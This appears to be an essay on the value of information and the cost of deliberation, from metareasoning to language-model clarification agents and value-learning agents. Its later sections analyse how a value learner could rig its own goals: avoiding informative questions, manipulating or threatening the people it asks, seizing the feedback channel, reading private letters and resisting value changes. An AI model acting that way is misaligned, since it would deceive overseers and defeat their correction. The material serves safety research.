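The agent's problem becomes simpler when each unit of inquiry achieves less than the one before. Suppose that spending a share *x* of the wire makes the agent right with probability 1 − 0.4*e*^(−20*x*). With no inquiry it is right 60% of the time, and each further unit of wire removes about 18% of whatever doubt remains. The curve is an illustration and does not come from any measurement. The expected utility is

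$$100\,(1-x)\,\big(1-0.4\,e^{-20x}\big),$$

in which the first bracket shrinks as the agent spends more and the second grows.

| Wire spent on inquiry | Chance of choosing wrongly | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60.0 |
| 5 | 14.7% | 81.0 |
| 10 | 5.4% | 85.1 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 79.4 |
| 40 | 0.01% | 60.0 |

The maximum is where *e*^(20*x*) = 8.4 − 8*x*, which gives *x* ≈ 0.101. The agent should spend about 10 units and act with about 5% of doubt left. At that point, spending another unit of wire on finding out would gain as much from better accuracy as it would lose by leaving less wire for the product. Spending 40 units, the break-even amount from the earlier sections, does no better than guessing. The agent does not need to find the maximum exactly, since spending anywhere from 7 to 14 units loses less than 1.5 units of expected utility.

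If the agent has 10,000 units and each unit of inquiry is as effective as before, the best amount to spend rises only to about 33 units, a third of one per cent of the stock, and the remaining doubt falls to about 0.05%. Each tenfold increase in the stock adds only about 11.5 units, because each unit spent removes the same percentage of the remaining doubt. So an agent with more at stake should investigate for longer but spend a smaller share of its stock. This conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. If inquiry used up more units when the stock was larger, for example because all the wire rusts while the agent waits, the best share would not shrink in this way.

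Some doubt may be impossible to remove. Suppose the chance of a wrong choice can never fall below 10%, so that the agent is right with probability 0.9 − 0.3*e*^(−20*x*). With 100 units of wire, the best amount to spend falls slightly, from 10.1 to 9.3 units, and the agent acts with about a 15% chance of being wrong. With 10,000 units, it spends about 32 and acts with just over a 10% chance of being wrong. An agent that kept investigating until it was 95% sure would use up all its wire and never reach that level.

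The inquiry may also be too weak to be worth starting. If each unit removed less than 1.5% of the remaining doubt, the agent with 100 units should guess. Checking only the first unit is reliable here because returns diminish from the start. In the case of the workers, the same check would wrongly lead the agent not to begin.

### Thinking about how much to think

All of these rules require calculation, which itself takes time and energy. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it. If all of Pandora's boxes are alike, her best policy has the same form, since she stops at the first reward above a fixed level. But she calculates that level from the fees and the odds, whereas Simon's decision makers adjust their standard as they learn how hard good options are to find.

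I. J. Good, whose proof about free evidence appeared in the last section, kept the aim of maximising expected utility but counted the time and effort of thinking as a loss, which he called "type II" rationality. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned a similar idea into a method for programs. They treated each computation as an action, whose value was the improvement it was expected to make in the program's eventual choice, minus the loss from the time it took. Reasoning about which reasoning to do is called metareasoning. Evaluating every sequence of computations would have taken too long, so Russell and Wefald often evaluated each one as if the program would act straight after it, which is the shortcut that fails with the workers.

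Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) shows that finding the best plan of deliberation can itself be very hard. In one example, a newspaper company has until morning to improve the routes of its delivery trucks in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save in each city. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 by instead spending all of them on the third city, where shorter efforts achieve much less. The paper proves that this kind of allocation problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

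Another difficulty is that the best next test can depend on earlier results. In another of their examples, a robot can dig for gold at site A, silver at site B or copper at site C, or not dig. Gold is worth 5, silver 3, copper 2 and not digging 1. The robot has five units of time for tests, which take two units at A, three at B and two at C. It should test for silver first. If the test is positive, it should test for gold next, because copper could no longer change its choice. If the test is negative, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there than gold. Conitzer and Sandholm show that choosing the best first test is NP-hard, or at least as hard as the newspaper problem, even if the agent can examine each option only once and each turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. In general, it is even harder to choose tests for finding out which state the world is in.

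These results cover exact solutions in the worst case. The newspaper problem becomes easy if every city's savings show diminishing returns throughout, though Conitzer and Sandholm note that real algorithms often have a set-up phase that improves nothing. An agent can also settle for an approximate plan. In the example with the smooth curve, it could miss the best amount by several units and lose very little.

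### The regress

If an agent should deliberate about how long to deliberate, it seems it should also deliberate about how long to spend on that, and so on without end. In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman gave conditions under which this whole series amounts to a single decision problem that already includes the choice of how to decide.

Moral uncertainty leads to a similar regress. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, describes Ada, who sets environmental policy and does not know how to weigh future people against present ones. She could maximise expected value across her moral views or act on the view she finds most likely. To choose between these rules, she needs a higher-level rule, and she may be unsure about that too.

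One reply, which Harris attributes to the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, is that every person reaches a level beyond which she can't reason, and should act on her best estimate there. In 2021 Philip Trammell gave another reply, a set of conditions under which the judgements at successive levels converge on one value for each action. Suppose Ada's moral views put the value of a policy anywhere between 0 and 100. She is unsure between two higher-level rules, one of which places the value a quarter of the way up the range and the other three quarters. The range is now 25 to 75. If she is unsure between the same two rules at the next level, it narrows to 37.5 to 62.5, and it approaches 50 as she continues to higher levels. Trammell's theorem requires theories that give every action a number on a common scale, always choose a value strictly inside the range from the level below, and recur at every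 level. Harris doubts that many people's beliefs meet these conditions.

Harris's main objection to both replies is that they demand too much thought. Baxter, hurrying to an important presentation, sees a five-cent coin on the pavement. He has reasons for and against picking it up, but it would be foolish to stop and reason to the limit of his abilities, or to calculate where an infinite series of judgements converges. Harris's own rule is "when forced, do your best", which means that an agent forced to choose should take whatever option seems best given what it currently thinks. He argues that every choice is forced, because deliberating further is always one of the options. Baxter can take the coin, leave it, or think for another minute, and he has to do one of them now. More thought can gain him at most five cents and may make him late, so he should stop deliberating. Ada has far more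 at stake and may need to think for a long time.

The principle lets an agent act without first settling every higher-level question, but it relies on the agent's rough judgement of what more thinking is worth. Harris expects that value to fall gradually as the agent deliberates. The workers are a counterexample, because the value of the next interview rises from 0 to 10 units after a single answer. If the agent's best guess considers only the next step, the agent will stop too early. Harris also concedes that an agent that doubts his principle may start another regress, and that the principle does not help with that one.

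He then asks whether an agent with no limit on its reasoning should deliberate forever. If each step uses a little time, an agent that never stops thinking forgoes every chance to use what it has learned. It would do much better to deliberate most of the time and occasionally act. If each step uses energy, the case against endless deliberation is stronger, because the agent would eventually burn the whole universe as fuel and leave nothing to improve. Harris recommends deliberating up to some finite point, then using the remaining energy to bring about the best state the agent can identify. In the wire example, too, the agent's reasoning and actions draw on the same stock. Harris allows one exception, for an agent that places infinite value on deliberation itself. He offers no solution for an agent that can think instantly and without using energy, but he considers such an agent physically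 impossible.

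## 2000 to 2026: machines that weigh a question to their user against its cost

A program that advises a user can value a question about her preferences the way Good valued an observation, treating her possible answers as the possible results. In 2000 the computer scientists Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed choosing questions by this method, starting from a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions. The program then asks only questions whose answers could change its recommendation.

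### The value of one question

*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier 2012, first presented in 2005) applies this idea to choosing a rental car. The program asks whether an option is worth more than a given number on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Users don't have to think in numbers. To find out whether a car is worth more than 0.6, the program can ask whether the user would prefer that car for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of the best car and a 40% chance of the worst.

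Suppose the program knows that the user's utility for a hatchback is 0.6, while her utility for a van is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The van's expected utility is 0.5, so the program would recommend the hatchback. But it can first ask whether her utility for the van is above 0.6. She will say yes with probability 0.4, and the van's expected utility then rises to 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the hatchback's. If she says no, the recommendation stays the same. The question is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

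Learning the van's exact utility would also be worth 0.08, because the program's choice depends only on whether that utility is above 0.6. Asking whether it is above 0.5 would split the possibilities evenly but would be worth only 0.075. The best threshold is the utility at which the van would tie with the best alternative. Braziunas and Boutilier derive a formula for it that also covers more complicated cases.

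Their rental problem has 26 variables and about 62 billion possible configurations, so a user can't compare many complete cars. They split the utility function into 13 parts, each depending on at most five variables. The user compares a few features at a time and assumes default values for any others that interact with them. The program took about a second to choose each question, even with 378 unknown numbers in the utility function.

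To test the program, Braziunas and Boutilier simulated users with randomly drawn utility functions. They measured its error as the utility a user would lose by taking its recommendation instead of the best car. Within 50 questions, the program had at least halved its initial error, whereas asking at random removed at most 20% of the error in 100 questions. After 20 to 30 questions, on average, no single further question had any value, and the program then chose its questions at random. It might not have found the best car by then, because it evaluated questions one at a time, the shortcut that failed with the factory workers.

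### Reducing uncertainty or improving the choice

Many programs instead ask the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty, usually measured in bits. To see how the two methods differ, suppose the customer in the wire example also cares whether the box is blue or green. The customer is equally likely to want either colour, and getting the right one adds 2 units of utility.

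Asking about the colour provides one bit of information. Asking about the product provides slightly less, 0.97 bits, because the agent already considers paperclips more likely. An agent that maximises information gain therefore asks about the colour first. But that answer is worth only 1 unit, while the answer about the product is worth 40. If each question uses up 2 units of wire, the agent should ask about the product and guess the colour. With 10,000 units of wire, the answer about the product would be worth 4,000 units but still provide 0.97 bits.

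Information gain has an advantage when people find some questions hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that show a person several movements and ask which she prefers. A robot using an earlier method, designed to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, could ask her to choose between reaching for a plate at 4.9 and at 5.1 metres per second. She can't tell these apart, so her answer reveals almost nothing. Showing her two identical movements gets the highest possible score under that method.

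A robot can choose what to ask a person by calculating each question's information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's preferences. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. People who tried a robot that used this method reported that its questions were easier.

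Bıyık and colleagues also give a stopping theorem, which Bıyık restates in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022). The robot should stop if and only if every question's cost exceeds its information gain. This rule is right for a list of questions fixed in advance, because separate answers overlap and together provide no more information than the sum of what each would provide alone.

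A robot that reacts to the answers can sometimes do better than one that follows the theorem's rule. Suppose it is 90% sure of one of two hypotheses, and each answer is right 80% of the time. The first answer provides about 0.105 bits of information, but if it contradicts the favoured hypothesis, a second provides about 0.239. If each question costs 0.11 bits, a robot following the rule asks nothing. Asking one question, and a second only if the first answer contradicts the favoured hypothesis, would gain about 0.03 bits on average after costs.

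The theorem also requires the cost to be in bits, and nobody knows how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a test of the rule in four simulated environments. The experimenters first ran 100 simulated users and set the cost so that the rule would stop at about the point where learning levelled off. With that cost, it stopped near the best point in all four environments. The test shows that the rule works once somebody has done the hard part, finding the right cost.

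### Asking until no question is worth its price

In January 2026, Dong, Hu and colleagues applied the decision-based rule to language models in *Value of Information*. The model lists possible questions and assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question, it simulates the possible answers, estimates how much they would improve its choice, and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none has a net value above zero.

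In the first task, a version of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases from a real patient's conversation with a doctor, for a reward of 10. Dong and colleagues compared their rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model reported a chosen level of confidence. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a penalty of 0.05 per question. It shows the fixed-number and confidence methods at their best-scoring settings. The score is the reward from ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the penalties for the questions asked.

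| Method | Animals right | Questions | Diagnoses right | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 0 | 6% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Model decides when to stop | 68% | 17.8 | 53% | 6.3 | 2.89 |
| Always ask 10 | 60% | 10 | 78% | 10 | 8.30 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 8.5 | 65% | 6.5 | 7.84 |
| Value of information | 74% | 11.5 | 78% | 8.0 | 9.07 |

Two games show why a single confidence level is a poor stopping rule. In the diagnosis game, the model reached 90% confidence after nine questions but was wrong. The value-of-information agent continued to the thirteenth question and got the right answer. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with the right answer and only 55% confidence, because more certainty about the animal was not worth further questions. The agent using the confidence rule continued to the seventeenth.

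The rule's advantage was smaller elsewhere, and fixed strategies sometimes scored slightly higher. With 0.01 deducted per question, always asking 20 questions about each animal and 10 about each disease scored 14.40, compared with 14.14 for the rule. In a shopping task, the agent had to buy a product from a description that left out details such as size or colour. With 0.05 deducted per question, an agent using the rule asked 1.7 questions on average and scored 0.52 after deductions, while an agent that never asked scored 0.54.

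In a third task, the agent saw five of a user's past choices between flights and had to predict the next one. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, it asked 1.5 questions on average and earned a reward of 0.36, compared with 0.17 without questions. Always asking four questions did no better. With a penalty of 0.05, it asked 0.8 questions and its reward fell to 0.29, or 0.25 after penalties. It would have scored 0.28 after penalties if it had asked as many questions as it did when the penalty was 0.01. An agent that looks only one question ahead can be expected to ask too few, although errors in its probabilities could also explain the result.

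Dong and colleagues tried a wider range of penalties per question in Twenty Questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rule beat the best alternative at penalties up to 0.05, but at 0.10 it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it lost 0.96, while never asking would have lost nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities can't expect to lose by following this rule, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Its probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

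The paper reports that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but its tables show an alternative scoring higher in at least four, by small margins in two of them. The size of the gains is also uncertain. For Gemini at a price of 0.05, the rule leads the best alternative by 1.36 in one table and by 0.26 in another.

### Acting first and accepting a correction

An agent can also learn by acting, if the user will correct its mistakes. Suppose the agent with the wire can ask the customer what he wants, which uses up 3 units and leaves 97 for the right product. Or it can turn 5 units into paperclips and show them to him. If he wanted staples, he complains and the agent makes staples from the other 95. The expected utility of acting first is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 95 = 98, compared with 97 for asking, so the agent should act without asking. If he would see nothing until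 all the wire was gone, asking would be far better, because the expected utility of guessing would be only 60.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that takes such corrections into account when deciding whether to ask a question. A language model proposes several descriptions of what the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then estimates the value of asking and the value of acting, including what it would learn from a correction, and asks only if asking is worth more.

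They tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, such as who won a championship, with no year given. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and also judged the final answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Messages carried no penalty up to a word limit and an increasing penalty beyond it. The next table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when its first answer was final. The ranges run from the tightest word limits to the loosest.

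| Method | Questions | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.495 |
| Model trained to ask | 3.3 | 0.451 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Model reasons about whether to ask | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Information gain minus cost | 2.0–9.1 | 0.526–0.536 |
| REVOIR | 1.9–5.6 | 0.537–0.553 |
| Majority vote of 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model sees the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

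The version that maximised information gain needed about five questions to reach its best score of 0.540, while REVOIR needed three to reach the same score. With the loosest word limits, it asked nine questions and scored no better than REVOIR did with two, because it kept narrowing down the user's meaning after this had stopped improving the answer. The majority vote scored slightly higher than REVOIR but used far more computation. All these differences are small given that the automatic judge's choices matched people's in 41 of 57 comparisons.

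When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR reached 0.57 with a total of 3.6 questions and corrections, and the information-gain version reached 0.58 with 6.9. REVOIR was the only method whose total fell when corrections were allowed. But a wrong answer in this test only requires the user to write a correction. A wrong purchase or a deleted file could do much more harm, and the user might not notice it in time.

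In the second task, the agent prepared meals in a simulated household for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Each question carried a penalty of 0.0005, so it was worth asking if it was expected to raise the share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users in the examples. A model trained for this task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same share as an agent that always asked, while asking about an eleventh as many questions.

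### Models that judge for themselves

In the Twenty Questions results above, GPT-4.1 asked too many questions about animals and too few about diseases when it chose its own stopping point without an explicit calculation. It used six more questions per animal than the value-of-information rule and was right less often. It asked fewer questions about each disease and missed nearly half the diagnoses, although a diagnosis was worth ten times as much.

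More reasoning does not reliably correct this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. They found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of working out whether to ask.

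### Prices and real users

In these experiments, when someone sets a penalty for each question, an agent that estimates how answers would change its choice usually stops asking at a better point than one that stops after a fixed number of questions or at a set confidence level. But the tasks were short, with at most 20 questions in the animal game, and Dong and colleagues gave the agent a list of every possible animal and disease. REVOIR's model writes its own list of possible meanings, but it still can't properly value a question about a meaning that isn't on the list.

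The experimenters also chose the penalty for each question. A fixed penalty does not reflect that a tenth interruption may annoy a person more than the first. The simulated users answered patiently and knew what they wanted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR also coped with an inattentive simulated user, but they leave tests with real users to future work. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn that accuracy on recorded data does not by itself predict whether an assistant will help people in practice.

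People take both doubt and cost into account when they decide whether to ask. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify*, gave 125 people scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list every drink, list only the kind the customer probably wants, or ask what the customer wants. Participants who were unsure what the customer wanted tended to list everything when the menu was short and to ask when it was long.

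In their model, a correctly targeted answer is worth 1, a wrongly targeted one is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 minus a penalty for reciting it. The value of perfect information is then either the chance of guessing the wrong kind of drink or the penalty for the full list, whichever is smaller. If either is close to zero, there is little reason to ask. They assume that people become steadily more likely to ask as this value rises, with no sharp cut-off.

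In a second experiment, 120 people responded more crudely to uncertainty. They imagined a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a 100-point scale, they rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask which one when there were two cabinets instead of one. A third cabinet made no difference, although it raises the chance of a wrong guess from a half to two thirds. Participants were also somewhat more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Both experiments used imaginary situations, so nobody had to wait for an answer or put up with repeated questions.

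An agent may also ask a question to get permission. Tang and colleagues separate the record of what the user has authorised from the agent's beliefs about what he wants, and only a verified act of consent can change that record. If the agent with the wire is 99% sure that the customer wants staples, his answer is worth at most one unit as information, but the agent may still have to ask him before it melts down his paperclips.

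## 2011 to 2020: agents built to learn their own goals

The programs in the last section estimate what a user wants for the length of one task. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described an agent that would go on learning its goal for as long as it acted. As the LessWrong wiki entry *value learning* recounts, he thought that an agent built to maximise a reward signal could collect high rewards without achieving what its designers value. He proposed giving it a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each one a probability, based on what the agent has done and observed. Such an agent is a value learner, and it chooses the action

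$$\arg\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid e,a)\,\sum_i P(i\mid h)\,u_i(h).$$

Here *e* is the agent's evidence so far, and *h* is a complete history of everything the agent does and observes. *P*(*h* | *e*, *a*) is the probability of that history if the agent now takes action *a*. The term *u*ᵢ(*h*) is the utility that candidate *i* gives the history, and *P*(*i* | *h*) is the credence the rule assigns to candidate *i* after that history. The inner sum is a mixture of the candidates, weighted by the credences the agent will have at the end.

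In the wire example, the formula gives the agent a reason to ask. If the customer says "staples", the agent becomes certain of staples, and each one it makes counts in full. If it makes paperclips without asking, its credence in paperclips stays at 0.6, so each one counts for only 0.6.

### Evidence as a reason to gather resources

A value learner gains from anything that makes its evidence more informative, such as the customer's time, access to his records, or computing power to interpret them. It can also gain from stockpiling wire to trade for an answer. Suppose the answer takes 50 units of wire. An agent with 100 units guesses, for an expected utility of 60. An agent with 150 units trades 50 for the answer and turns the other 100 into the right product, for a utility of 100 instead of the 90 it would expect from guessing. The extra 50 units raise expected utility by 40, compared with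 30 if the agent could never learn the answer.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent that acts in several regions and can use resources from one region in another. Nothing that happens in some of these regions affects the agent's utility. Suppose it can exploit such a region with a plan that returns whatever it borrows, as solar panels eventually repay the energy used to build them. They prove that adding this plan never lowers the agent's utility, provided the plan borrows only resources that the agent is not using elsewhere. If the extra resources allow a better action in another region, the agent takes them. It trades with others only while trade brings it more than force would.

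Their model supports the general claim that resources are useful. But the agent in it already knows its utility function, so the model does not show how many resources an agent unsure of its goals would take.

The ceiling on the value of information limits what a value learner will give up for evidence, but not what other people may lose. Suppose the agent can settle the question by reading the customer's private letters, which uses no wire. If both candidate functions assign the intrusion a loss of 50, reading the letters brings 50 and guessing brings 60, so the agent does not read them. If only the paperclip function assigns that loss, the expected loss is 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is less than the 40 the answer is worth, so the agent reads them. A loss that neither function includes does not restrain the agent at all, as with the melted paperclips.

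If the agent has 1,000 units of wire, it reads the letters even if both candidates count the loss of 50, because the answer is then worth 400. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a harsher example, in which an agent forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about his preferences.

### Cake or death

A value learner may also gain by influencing what it learns. Armstrong illustrates this with a case based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in a utility function that counts only cakes and 0.5 in one that counts only deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it loses nothing by first asking which function is right.

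Dewey's formula gives the sensible answer if the agent considers both replies equally likely. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Without asking, the agent's best option is to cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it asks.

This choice reverses if a small programming error makes the agent score every history with its present credences instead of its final ones. The cake it would bake after hearing "cake" counts for only 0.5, and the three deaths after hearing "death" count for 1.5. Asking therefore averages 1, less than the 1.5 from not asking. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. The agent judges its future choices by its present values, so it tends to resist any change to those values.

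The sophisticated version of the problem remains even when the program uses the right credences. Suppose the agent has worked out that it will hear "cake" if it asks. If it asks, it makes one cake and scores 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at 0.5 and causing three deaths scores 1.5. So it doesn't ask, which Armstrong compares to plausible deniability. If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would raise its score from 1.5 to 3, and it would accept a loss of up to 1.5 to hear it.

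A Bayesian agent with a factual question has no such motive, because it believes a reliable informant's answer as soon as it knows what that answer would be. In the cake case, however, the designers' rule changes the agent's credences only when somebody actually gives the answer.

Besides keeping silent, an agent that understands the people it asks can manipulate the answers it gets. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use ambiguous language. It could also choose examples that lead people to the principle it prefers. For instance, people often judge pulling a lever to divert a train differently from pushing someone in front of it, even when each act kills one person to save several. In extreme cases, the agent could threaten people or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

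### Credences that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong's remedy is to require that, for every candidate *i* and every action *a*,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{\text{later}}(i)\mid a\big]=P_{\text{now}}(i).$$

The left-hand side is the credence in candidate *i* that the agent expects to have after taking action *a*. Armstrong calls the condition "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can still learn. Asking may move its credence in cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as it considers both outcomes equally likely. But if it knows that it would hear "cake", its expected credence after asking is 1, so its present credence must also be 1, and it bakes the cake whether or not it asks.

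However, the condition fails for statements that link values to facts. Suppose the agent can make either three cakes or one death, or either one cake or three deaths, and will find out which before it acts. With a credence of 0.5 in each goal, it expects to score 1.5 by making three of whichever is easier. If a reliable informant tells it that the right goal is the harder one, its expected score falls to 1. The agent would rather not hear this, although its credences in cake and death would both stay at 0.5.

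Armstrong therefore also requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact. If the agent expects the informant to name whichever goal is hard, it must already be certain that cake is right if cake is hard, and that death is right if death is hard. It then gains nothing by avoiding the informant. Armstrong admits that he does not know how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

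An agent that meets the condition investigates its goals only to make better decisions. Its designers might want it to be more curious, at least early on, but Armstrong points out that the equation would no longer hold if they added a bonus for learning. The agent might then avoid anyone whose opinion could make it less sure of what it had learned.

He also proposes a simpler design, which compensates the agent for changing its goal. *Proper value learning through indifference* explains that the compensation can be in utility instead of money. Suppose the agent's score is the number of paperclips it makes, and it expects to make 100. If its designers switched its goal to staples, it would expect to make 80. After the switch, its score is the number of staples, minus 80, plus 100. It expects a score of 100 either way, so it neither resists nor encourages the switch.

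The agent is then also indifferent to learning its goal, and would not give up any wire to find out whether it should make staples instead. Before the switch, it would sacrifice any number of future staples for one extra paperclip.

### Rigging the learning process

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a general account of when an agent can manipulate what it learns. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the agent's history is complete. The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment. The process is riggable if some course of action would change the mixture of reward functions the agent expects, and unriggable otherwise.

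Their example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor function yields 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever function that parent names. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents might say:

- If the parents always agree, but the child does not know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
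- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child expects an even mixture whoever it asks, but when the parents disagree, its choice of parent determines its career.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

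In the last case, suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Good's theorem does not rule out this kind of choice, because asking a parent determines the child's goal instead of revealing it.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable process that makes the same predictions and leads to the same best behaviour. But the constructed goals may be odd. When the parents answer independently and both would say "banker", one construction gives the child 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function, a goal that neither parent suggested.

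Another theorem shows that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the best policy is certain to do worse by all of them than some other policy. An unriggable process never leads to this, but the agent can still abuse it. For example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward function so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses its goal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

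They also simulated agents on a small grid. The money and the stethoscope, which stood for a medical career, were each one step from the start. The father was closer than the mother, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it reached. A second agent treated the right reward function as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, and Armstrong and colleagues used that definition as the standard of correctness. The table shows the average reward from each agent's best policy.

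| Parents' answers | Standard agent's policy | By its own measure | By the mother's answer | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody, take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely | Ask the father, do what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, unknown which | Ask the father, do what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

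When the process is riggable, the standard agent spends the wrong amount on inquiry. In the first row, it uses up 0.4 to hear an answer it already knows. In the second, it refuses to ask because the answer would make it give up an easy reward. In the third row, where the process is unriggable but influenceable, it asks the closer parent even though the answer may be wrong.

The second agent illustrates a general remedy. An agent told to pursue the goal that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to pursue the goal that somebody would have written had it never been switched on. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers must define a great deal in advance for this to work, including what counts as asking a parent. They also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running is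 almost certainly riggable.

### Paying for an honest estimate

Designers may also want an agent to tell them how well it expects to do. Armstrong has proposed paying for this information. Let *u* be the utility of the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *r* be the estimate of *u* that the agent reports. Instead of *u*, the agent maximises

$$u^{\#}=f(r)+(u-r)\,f'(r),$$

where *f* is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and *f*′ is its slope. The formula gives the height at *u* of the line that touches the curve at *r*. Such a line never rises above the curve, so the agent's expected payment is highest when it reports exactly the utility it expects.

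The payment also encourages the agent to investigate. The curve makes evidence valuable, as Ramsey's V-shaped graph does, but here the agent gains from learning about *u* even when this can no longer change what it does.

For example, suppose the agent's machines have started on paperclips and cannot change to staples, and *u* is the share of the original wire that becomes the right product. With *f*(*r*) = *r*², the agent gets 0.6² = 0.36 if it reports 0.6 without checking. If it spends a share *x* of its wire on finding out whether paperclips are right, it gets 0.6(1 − *x*)² on average. This is more than 0.36 when *x* is below about 0.225, so the agent would use up to 22 of its 100 units of wire to find out, even though the answer cannot change what it makes.

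Designers can reduce this waste by making the curve flatter. With *f*(*r*) = *ar*² + (1 − *a*)*r*, where *a* is between 0 and 1, the agent never gives up more than *a*/4 of expected utility to improve its estimate. If *a* = 0.05, it would spend less than two units of wire in the same situation. But it would then lose only 0.0005 by reporting an estimate that is off by 0.1, compared with 0.01 when *a* = 1, so it may not calculate the estimate carefully.

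Other curves are dangerous. With *f*(*r*) = −log(1 − *r*), the payment grows without limit as *r* approaches 1, so the agent would prefer a gamble with a 1% chance of the best outcome and a 99% chance of the worst to almost any safe result, provided it learns the outcome before it reports. With *f*(*r*) = *r*² − 0.75*r* + 0.5, the agent gets 0.5 by making sure that *u* is 0, but only 0.41 if it expects 0.6 and learns nothing more. If *u* has neither an upper nor a lower limit, no choice of *f* limits how much utility the agent might give up for information.

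### Later corrections

A later version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* keeps the idea of an uninfluenceable process but points out that an agent could still speed up its learning by harmful means. An agent that infers the intended reward function directly is also very sensitive to its initial assumptions. It never observes that function, so it cannot learn from experience how reliably the user's behaviour reveals it, and its designers must specify that reliability in advance. An agent that learns from what the user would have done in an imagined case avoids this problem, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in that case.

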